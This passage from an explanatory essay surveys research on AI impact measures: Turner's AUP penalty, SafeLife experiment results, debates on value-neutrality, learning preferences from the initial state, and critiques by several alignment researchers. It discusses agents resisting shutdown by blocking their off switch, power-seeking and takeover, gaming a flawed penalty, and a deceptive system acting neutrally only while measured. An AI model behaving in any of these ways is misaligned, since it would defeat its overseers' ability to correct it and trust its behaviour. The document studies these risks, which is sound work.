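In the same issue, Flo summarized a post by Stuart Armstrong on this weakness and concluded that researchers should look at power from people's perspective instead of the agent's. Filan later raised a similar point with Turner, saying that a broken vase seems bad because people lose the use of it, whatever the robot might have done with it. Turner said he measured the robot's abilities largely because they are easier to specify. Designers know which actions the robot can take, but what a person can do is much harder to quantify.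 He added that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how far people's prospects can fall. He acknowledged that this assumes the robot's abilities reflect people's, which is not always true.

Turner had already proposed two main changes to the formula in the last part of the sequence. One was to penalize only increases in the agent's abilities. The original AUP penalizes changes in both directions, but if the conjecture is right, only gains in power need a penalty. This still discourages an agent from blocking its off switch, since that counts as an increase. However, a penalty on increases alone does not discourage the agent from breaking a vase, because that reduces what it can do. Impact measures were originally meant to prevent this kind of side effect.

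His other change was to drop the auxiliary rewards and penalize the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. A paperclip maker would still be rewarded for making paperclips, but it would be penalized for putting itself in a position to make far more of them. The penalty is then based on the goal the agent actually pursues. An agent might gain a great deal of power without getting better at an arbitrary auxiliary goal, but it has no use for power that does not help with its own goal.

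This addresses the auxiliary rewards more directly than it addresses Shah's point about beliefs. An optimal agent still foresees its own gains, so the formula must compare them with a hypothetical baseline, such as what the agent could achieve after doing nothing. Shah knew of both changes when he wrote his opinion, and he remained less optimistic about the implementation than Turner was. Turner himself valued AUP more for clearing up confusion than as a solution to alignment.

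### SafeLife

This argument concerned agents far more capable than any that existed, but Turner was also testing the original formula in larger worlds. The gridworlds had only dozens of states, and most had a single side effect to avoid. SafeLife, a benchmark by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, has billions of states. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid where each cell lives or dies at each step depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. These simple rules can produce complicated, chaotic patterns.

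SafeLife adds an agent that can move around and create or destroy living cells next to it. Its tasks include building some patterns, removing others and reaching an exit. The levels also contain green patterns unrelated to the task, which the agent should leave alone. This can be difficult because cells next to the agent stop changing, so it can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it. Shah liked the benchmark because the side effects arise from the rules of the game instead of being written in by hand.

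Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, could not give each state a random reward, as Turner had done in the gridworlds, because the agent would have needed far too much experience to learn how to pursue it. They trained the agent in three stages instead:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress each screen it sees into a single number, from which it tries to reconstruct the screen.
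2. That number becomes the only auxiliary reward. The agent spends a million steps learning how well each action would serve it.
3. The agent trains on the real task for 3.9 million steps, with the usual AUP penalty for changing its ability to earn the auxiliary reward. The weight of the penalty rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody tells the agent that green cells matter. To score side effects, the researchers compared the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the level had evolved without the agent. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 points.

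The researchers mainly compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. They also tested a simple penalty for every cell that differs from its starting value. The AUP figures in the table are relative to PPO.

| Task | AUP: side effects | AUP: reward | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
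| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |

The simple penalty did well on side effects in the three tasks where the level doesn't change unless the agent acts. In those tasks, penalizing any change from the start is nearly the same as penalizing what the hidden score counts. In the fourth task, where new cells appear at random, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. That task is therefore the most informative of the four, and AUP clearly did best on it.

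DQN, another standard algorithm trained without a penalty, learned more slowly on the first task but eventually earned more reward than AUP. A version of AUP that replaced the autoencoder with a random weighting of the screen's pixels cut side effects by 48% in the task with random new cells, but only slightly in the others. So an arbitrary auxiliary reward can be enough to reduce side effects, but one that captures some of the screen's structure is more reliable.

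Turner and colleagues did not know why a single auxiliary reward worked so well. They again suspected that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated, so destroying a pattern would affect almost any auxiliary reward. But one of the much smaller gridworlds had needed about five auxiliary rewards, and in SafeLife, four or eight gave worse results than one. They also wondered whether the penalty helped the agent learn its task, since AUP sometimes earned more reward than PPO.

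These results come from the levels the agents trained on, eight in each set, and they varied considerably between sets. In a separate test on the first task, the researchers increased the number of levels, up to a new one in every episode. Side effects tended to rise, but even the worst setting of AUP caused fewer than PPO. Behavior was still sensitive to the weight of the penalty. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

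SafeLife is good evidence that AUP can reduce side effects in worlds with too many states to list. But its agents used the original formula and had no opportunity to gain power over anyone, so it does not test Turner's revised penalty. Turner had expected AUP to scale up, but with more engineering than it took. He remained somewhat pessimistic about applying such penalties directly to artificial general intelligence.

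### Turner's credences

Turner had ended *Reframing Impact* in 2020 by putting a probability on each of its main claims:

| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility theory describes how people feel impacted | 95% |
| Conceptual AUP prevents catastrophe, if the catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 85% |
| Agents trained by powerful reinforcement learning on arbitrary rewards generally try to take over the world | 75% |
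| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| Some version of AUP solves side effects for subhuman agents in an extremely wide class of real-world tasks | 65% |
| For superhuman agents, it is better to penalize gains in the ability to achieve their own goal than gains in other abilities | 65% |
| A simple closed-form solution to catastrophe avoidance exists | 25% |

The 25% covers only outer alignment, which is whether the objective that designers write down would be safe to pursue. Whether a trained system ends up pursuing that objective is a separate problem called inner alignment. Multiplying the credences for the conjecture and for conceptual AUP gives a probability of about 60% that the conjecture is true and the concept prevents catastrophe. Turner was much more confident in the idea than in anyone's ability to express it, or any alternative, in a simple formula. He also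 noted that his theorems make the unrealistic assumptions that the policy is optimal and the agent can fully observe its environment, but he still found them informative.

By 2021 he was less hopeful about using impact measures on advanced AI, even if somebody found the right formula. He told Filan that impact measures do not address inner alignment, and that maximizing an objective now seemed to him the wrong way to think about producing a safe system. He also expected competition to undermine them. If developers had a knob that set how much impact their systems could have, each would be under pressure to set it a little higher than its rivals, and he expected that someone would turn it too far.

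## Can an impact measure be value-neutral, safe and useful at once?

Turner worried that competition would push developers past the safe setting of an impact penalty, while Shah doubted that any setting was both safe and useful. In AN #25 Shah wrote that it would be hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still leave the agent able to do something useful. He repeated this in AN #49, adding that researchers were clearly aiming for neutrality and safety but usually said little about usefulness. He expected a strong trade-off that they would eventually have to deal with.

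His example concerned the first version of AUP, which limits the agent's total impact to N times that of a reference action. Suppose people understand and accept the reference action, but any other action makes them slightly more likely to turn the agent off. Under AUP, even a small change in that probability is a large impact. To illustrate with invented numbers, let utilities run from 0 to 1, the reference action have an impact of 0.0001, and N be 100. The agent's total impact is then limited to 0.01. If the agent could otherwise achieve its goals almost fully, an action that raises the chance of shutdown by two percentage points has an impact of about 0.02, twice the limit. The agent can therefore do little except repeat the reference action.

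Shah stated the requirements more exactly in the more detailed of the two posts listed in CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019). A designer first has to say which task rewards the measure is meant to work with. For AUP, these are all rewards with values between 0 and 1. The requirements are then:

- **Safety:** the agent causes no catastrophe, whichever of these rewards it pursues.
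- **Usefulness:** for at least one of these rewards, the agent does what people want despite the penalty.
- **Value-neutrality:** the designer chooses both the penalty and the set of rewards without drawing on human values.

The usefulness requirement is easy to meet, since a single reward is enough. Shah still feared that neither relative reachability nor AUP could be both useful and safe. A weak penalty would permit catastrophes, a strong one would block useful work, and he thought a penalty in between would do some of both. Turner's assumption that catastrophes take far more power than useful work implies that a penalty in between could prevent catastrophes and still allow useful work.

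No experiment has settled this question. The SafeLife agents completed tasks under a penalty, but no catastrophe was possible in that game. The guarantee in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* covers only the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which can be low even if one of those outcomes is a catastrophe.

### Armstrong's yellow light

In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Armstrong (2019) gives a more general argument against value-neutrality. He imagines an AI system that its designers call low-impact because it has only four possible outputs. Three of them turn on a green, a red or a blue light. The designers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war.

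No system can have a low impact according to every possible utility function, so somebody has to decide which functions count. Armstrong describes a utility function that assigns an enormous loss to any yellow light in one particular room during one particular hour and depends on nothing else. By that function, even starting a war, which obviously isn't low-impact, is harmless.

His less contrived example is a benevolent utility function that discounts the future so heavily that any delay in improving the world would be intolerable. Every action is also physically irreversible. An agent that avoids breaking a vase still disturbs the convection currents in the room, so a penalty that protects vases and ignores air currents depends on a judgment about what matters to people.

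The yellow-light example has less force against AUP, because a function limited to values between 0 and 1 can't outweigh all the others by assigning an enormous loss. But the designer still has to choose which functions to include and how to weight them, and Armstrong's argument applies to that choice.

Armstrong extended the argument to corrigibility, since that also requires a line between safe and dangerous behavior. In AN #49, Shah wrote that the argument resembled his own problem with impact measures but that he wouldn't apply it to corrigibility. He thought this might be because he was considering things an agent might naturally want, while Armstrong was considering every possible utility function. In the discussion under the post, Shah asked whether Armstrong wanted less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, and agreed that this level of confidence would require defining the relevant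 values.

There is some reason to treat corrigibility and value-neutral penalties differently, because a corrigible agent can rely on the values of the people who correct it, while a value-neutral penalty has to work without those values.

### Whether neutrality matters

Armstrong did not think designers needed a complete account of human values. People with very different moral views agree that a robot shouldn't smash vases needlessly and can ignore convection currents, so he thought such judgments were strictly easier to specify than everything people want.

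Krakovna took a similar position in April 2019, when Turner asked readers of the discussion site LessWrong why they were pessimistic about impact measures. Her greatest concern was that details nobody cares about would dominate a value-neutral measure. In the real world, a random utility function would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Limiting the agent to what people can perceive would hide the molecules but might also hide a poisonous gas. She concluded that value-neutrality was not very important in itself, as long as designing the measure was easier than learning human values in general. She thought a broad sample of things people care about might be enough.

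Turner asked whether Krakovna's objection applied if the agent's own survival was the only auxiliary goal. She agreed that it didn't, because survival is not a random goal. But a penalty based on survival alone wouldn't protect a vase, since breaking one usually doesn't affect whether the agent stays on.

Wei Dai, another participant, noticed this lower aim. Real-world side effects seemed to him too complex to capture, and AUP seemed to avoid the difficulty by targeting only catastrophic ones. He argued that people couldn't safely use such a system for ordinary purposes, such as inventing a better product. They would have to reserve it for reducing risks to humanity's survival, where lesser damage might be worth accepting. On this view, an agent that avoids only catastrophic side effects is much less useful.

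Daniel Filan questioned whether a measure that draws on human values would be easier to build. Running a computer that does anything important gives off heat and alters people's schedules, which changes the weather, the partners people meet, and the children who are born. To ignore such effects, the measure would need a representation of the world very close to the one people use to judge outcomes. Filan suspected that obtaining this representation would take about as much human input as learning values, in which case designers could learn the values and drop the penalty. He called this an impression rather than a firm belief. Shah said the argument was a good example of the intuition behind his own doubts.

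Krakovna agreed that these butterfly effects were a major problem. People usually hold each other responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. If a penalty followed the same rule, an agent that predicted more than people can might cause harm through effects the penalty ignored. The simplest remedy she saw was to restrict the agent's ability to model the consequences of its actions, which would make it less useful.

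By 2021 she had moved closer to Shah. She told Filan on AXRP that a measure both value-neutral and useful was probably impossible, and she credited Shah with the point. She cited Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This matters only if the water was special in some way, and the robot can't tell whether it was without information about people's preferences. She still thought a separate penalty might help, even one learned from people, because people might find the reward easier to interpret if one part of it dealt only with low impact. She was not very certain of this.

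By then, little dispute remained over neutrality itself. The open question was whether low impact is much easier to specify than values, and some evidence counts against Armstrong's claim that people agree about low impact. Filan had collected the test cases that researchers had proposed for impact measures. In *Alignment Newsletter* #45 (February 2019), Shah observed that some pairs of these cases seemed hard to solve together and that in others the right behavior was unclear.

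Krakovna had suggested testing the measures in larger environments, such as Atari games, to find out how serious her concerns were. SafeLife was a step in that direction, but its designers had already left out most of the irrelevant detail that worried her and Filan, such as weather and air molecules.

### Learning from the initial state

Shah gave up value neutrality from the start in his own research. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a post republished on Robohub, he and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov point out that an impact penalty also discourages effects people want. A robot asked for coffee might buy a cup instead of making one, because making it would affect the water and the coffee maker.

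Their alternative relies on the fact that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A vase on a table is easy to knock over, so if it is still intact after people have lived around it for years, they have probably taken care not to break it. A robot can learn this when it is first switched on, without watching people act or asking them.

The algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It assumes that a person acted for T steps before the robot arrived, and it assigns each possible reward R a probability according to

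P(R | s₀) ∝ P(s₀ | R) × P(R),

where s₀ is the state the robot finds and P(R) is the probability of the reward before the robot looks. P(s₀ | R) is the chance that a person pursuing R would have left the world in that state. As an invented example, suppose someone who cares about the vase would leave it intact 99% of the time, and someone indifferent would do so 10% of the time. If the two were equally likely to begin with, finding the vase intact raises the probability that the person cares to about 91%.

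The robot needs an accurate model of how the world works. If it can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust settles by itself, it will infer that the owner wants dust. It also needs to describe the world in terms of sensible features, or it may conclude that people value this exact state and nothing else. The newsletter mentions both conditions, and Shah was not too worried about the first, since how the world works is a matter of fact that a powerful system should learn anyway. He was unsure whether the choice of features was also a matter of fact or closer to a value judgment, which is a version of Filan's worry about representations.

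Some mistakes would remain even with better features. The version Shah and his colleagues tested assumes that the person's activity ends when the robot arrives, so a robot delivered the day before its owner moves house might infer that the owner likes a living room full of boxes. A robot also can't learn from the initial state what people want from things they have never been able to affect.

RLSP corrected badly specified rewards in several gridworlds. The researchers did not run it in Krakovna's test worlds, where no person has arranged things beforehand, so its results there can't be compared directly with those of relative reachability. Shah also said that RLSP was not a replacement for an impact measure. It aims to prevent some bad outcomes, not all catastrophes, and he warned against having a superintelligent system maximize the preferences RLSP infers. The method therefore relaxes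 two of his three requirements to be more useful. Krakovna still saw it as a strength that RLSP effectively learns an impact measure from the starting state alone.

### Whether a solved measure would help

Turner had posted his question in response to a comment on his own funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, was supporting his research with $30,000. In the fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report, Oliver Habryka wrote that work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment, and that various other researchers agreed. He recommended the grant because he admired how Turner worked: he studied widely, wrote up his ideas early and asked for criticism. Habryka added that he probably would have recommended less money, or none, if researchers he trusted had not been enthusiastic about the impact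 measures themselves. Informed opinion was therefore divided, but Habryka's comment gives few reasons.

The replies to Turner included an objection, which Turner himself quoted, from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected things to go wrong gradually. In Christiano's scenario, AI makes the world change faster and faster until people no longer understand what is happening and can't accomplish anything without AI. They would want AI systems to help negotiate agreements and improve institutions, which are large effects. He couldn't see how the bad outcomes involved more impact than the intended ones. He thought a low-impact system would help if the world could build transformative AI, had decided not to, and feared doing so by accident, a situation he considered coherent but unlikely.

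Krakovna later made the opposite case on AXRP. She said many catastrophes can be described as side effects, such as an agent turning the Earth into paperclips because its task was to make them. A general rule of low impact might prevent such outcomes even if the agent never did exactly what people wanted. This is a good answer for a single agent that wrecks the world in pursuit of its task, but it doesn't answer Christiano's objection, because the world can gradually go wrong without any one system taking a drastic step.

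Vaniver, a LessWrong user, doubted that impact could be solved separately from the rest of alignment. Turner asked why getting the penalty right wouldn't be enough. Vaniver replied that if the task reward greatly overvalues some outcome, the agent will accept even a large, correctly measured penalty to obtain it. AUP limits the size of the task reward, which makes this less likely, but the weight of the penalty still has to be high enough.

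Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, was more concerned about a penalty that is slightly wrong. An agent that optimizes hard will look for whatever the penalty fails to count, so it can behave worse with a flawed penalty than with none. He preferred to limit how hard the agent optimizes. He conceded that such an agent might cause a catastrophe through negligence, whereas a low-impact agent would try to avoid one, but he thought that problem was easier to deal with.

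Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub, argued that an impact penalty would help with neither outer nor inner alignment. To solve outer alignment, the penalty would have to capture nearly everything people care about, and he saw little reason to have a penalty that did. He thought it would be even less useful for inner alignment, because adding a term to the training objective does little to a system that isn't pursuing that objective. An overseer who could inspect a system's internal workings might check them for low impact, but Hubinger thought checking for corrigibility was more promising.

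Matthew Barnett replied to critics in general that nobody meant impact measures to be a complete solution. He suggested more limited uses, such as restraining a system while its developers test it, or building one for a single restricted task. Aran Nayebi's 2025 design for corrigible agents also gives AUP a limited role. The agent has five objectives: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact, and earning a bounded task reward. It follows them in strict order of priority. The low-impact objective adapts AUP to an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world.

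Nayebi's design does not rely on the impact penalty to protect the off switch, although that protection was what Shah first admired in AUP. The design also treats low impact as one of a small set of values that designers choose, which is closer to Armstrong's position than to the original hope of neutrality. But if avoiding impact always takes priority over the task, no amount of task reward can compensate for a side effect, so Shah's doubt about usefulness still applies.

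### Research without a safeguard

Turner conceded much of this. When Shah and Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, expressed pessimism in an interview, he replied that he also had no good account of how impact measures would work for very advanced systems. He was instead excited about the research for its value in deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense.

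To explain the idea, Turner quoted a passage about infinity by Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research organization. Soares wrote that the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but a student today can think about it clearly using concepts worked out since. Turner believed that work on AUP had done something similar for power. In the settings his theory covers, for each state the agent can reach, a positive share of reward functions make it optimal to go there. People can therefore no longer dismiss the danger in those settings by saying that the goals for which an agent would seek power are a vanishingly small share of all goals, but they can still argue about which goals real systems are likely to have.

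Barnett recognized a weakness in this defense: almost any research could claim to reduce confusion. He answered that impact measures focus on a definite part of the problem, avoiding catastrophe, and that there had been visible progress. Turner also pointed to surprises, writing that two years earlier he would have thought it crazy that an agent could avoid side effects by preserving its ability to pursue a single random reward.

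Hubinger provided some independent support, because he found a new use for Turner's mathematics despite rejecting the original one. He wanted to check whether a system serves some goals better than others. His worry was that AI might be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to specify, so that these would gradually crowd out the other things people value. He called a system value-neutral if it helps all goals about equally, which is a different property from a measure that ignores human values. For an optimization procedure f, his score is

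neutrality(f) = standard deviation, over goals y, of [V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op)].

V_y is the value achieved for goal y, f(y) is the behavior f produces given that goal, and no-op means doing nothing. A lower score means a more neutral procedure. Suppose one procedure adds 10 units of value for each of three goals, and another adds 30 for one goal and nothing for the others. The average gain is 10 in both cases, so an average like AUP's doesn't distinguish them, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and about 14 for the second.

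Commenters raised two problems with the formula. One noted that no procedure can advance some goals, such as building perpetual motion machines, so even a fair procedure would score badly. Another warned that a deceptive system might behave neutrally only while being measured. Hubinger replied that the score should apply to the system's internal algorithm, not its outputs, but accepted that this would also require a guarantee that the system was not planning ahead. The newsletter's draft opinion took no strong position on the proposal, though it called the distribution of changes in attainable utility "a powerful mathematical object".

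Turner later raised a more basic difficulty. His website's copy of the essay on deconfusion now opens with the same warning about reward functions and goals as his December 2018 post. He now thinks a reward signal often acts more like a learning rate, which determines how strongly each experience changes the system. If so, subtracting an impact penalty from the reward changes which behavior training reinforces, but doesn't give the system the goal of having little impact.

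This criticism doesn't affect the SafeLife results, which measured what trained agents did. It does weaken the argument about power, which assumes an agent that has a reward as its goal and pursues it perfectly. The theorems remain valid, but applying them to trained systems requires a further argument about what goals training produces. In his warning, Turner says the mistake can seriously damage a person's understanding of how AI works. He had made the same mistake himself in the essay that defended his research as a cure for confusion.
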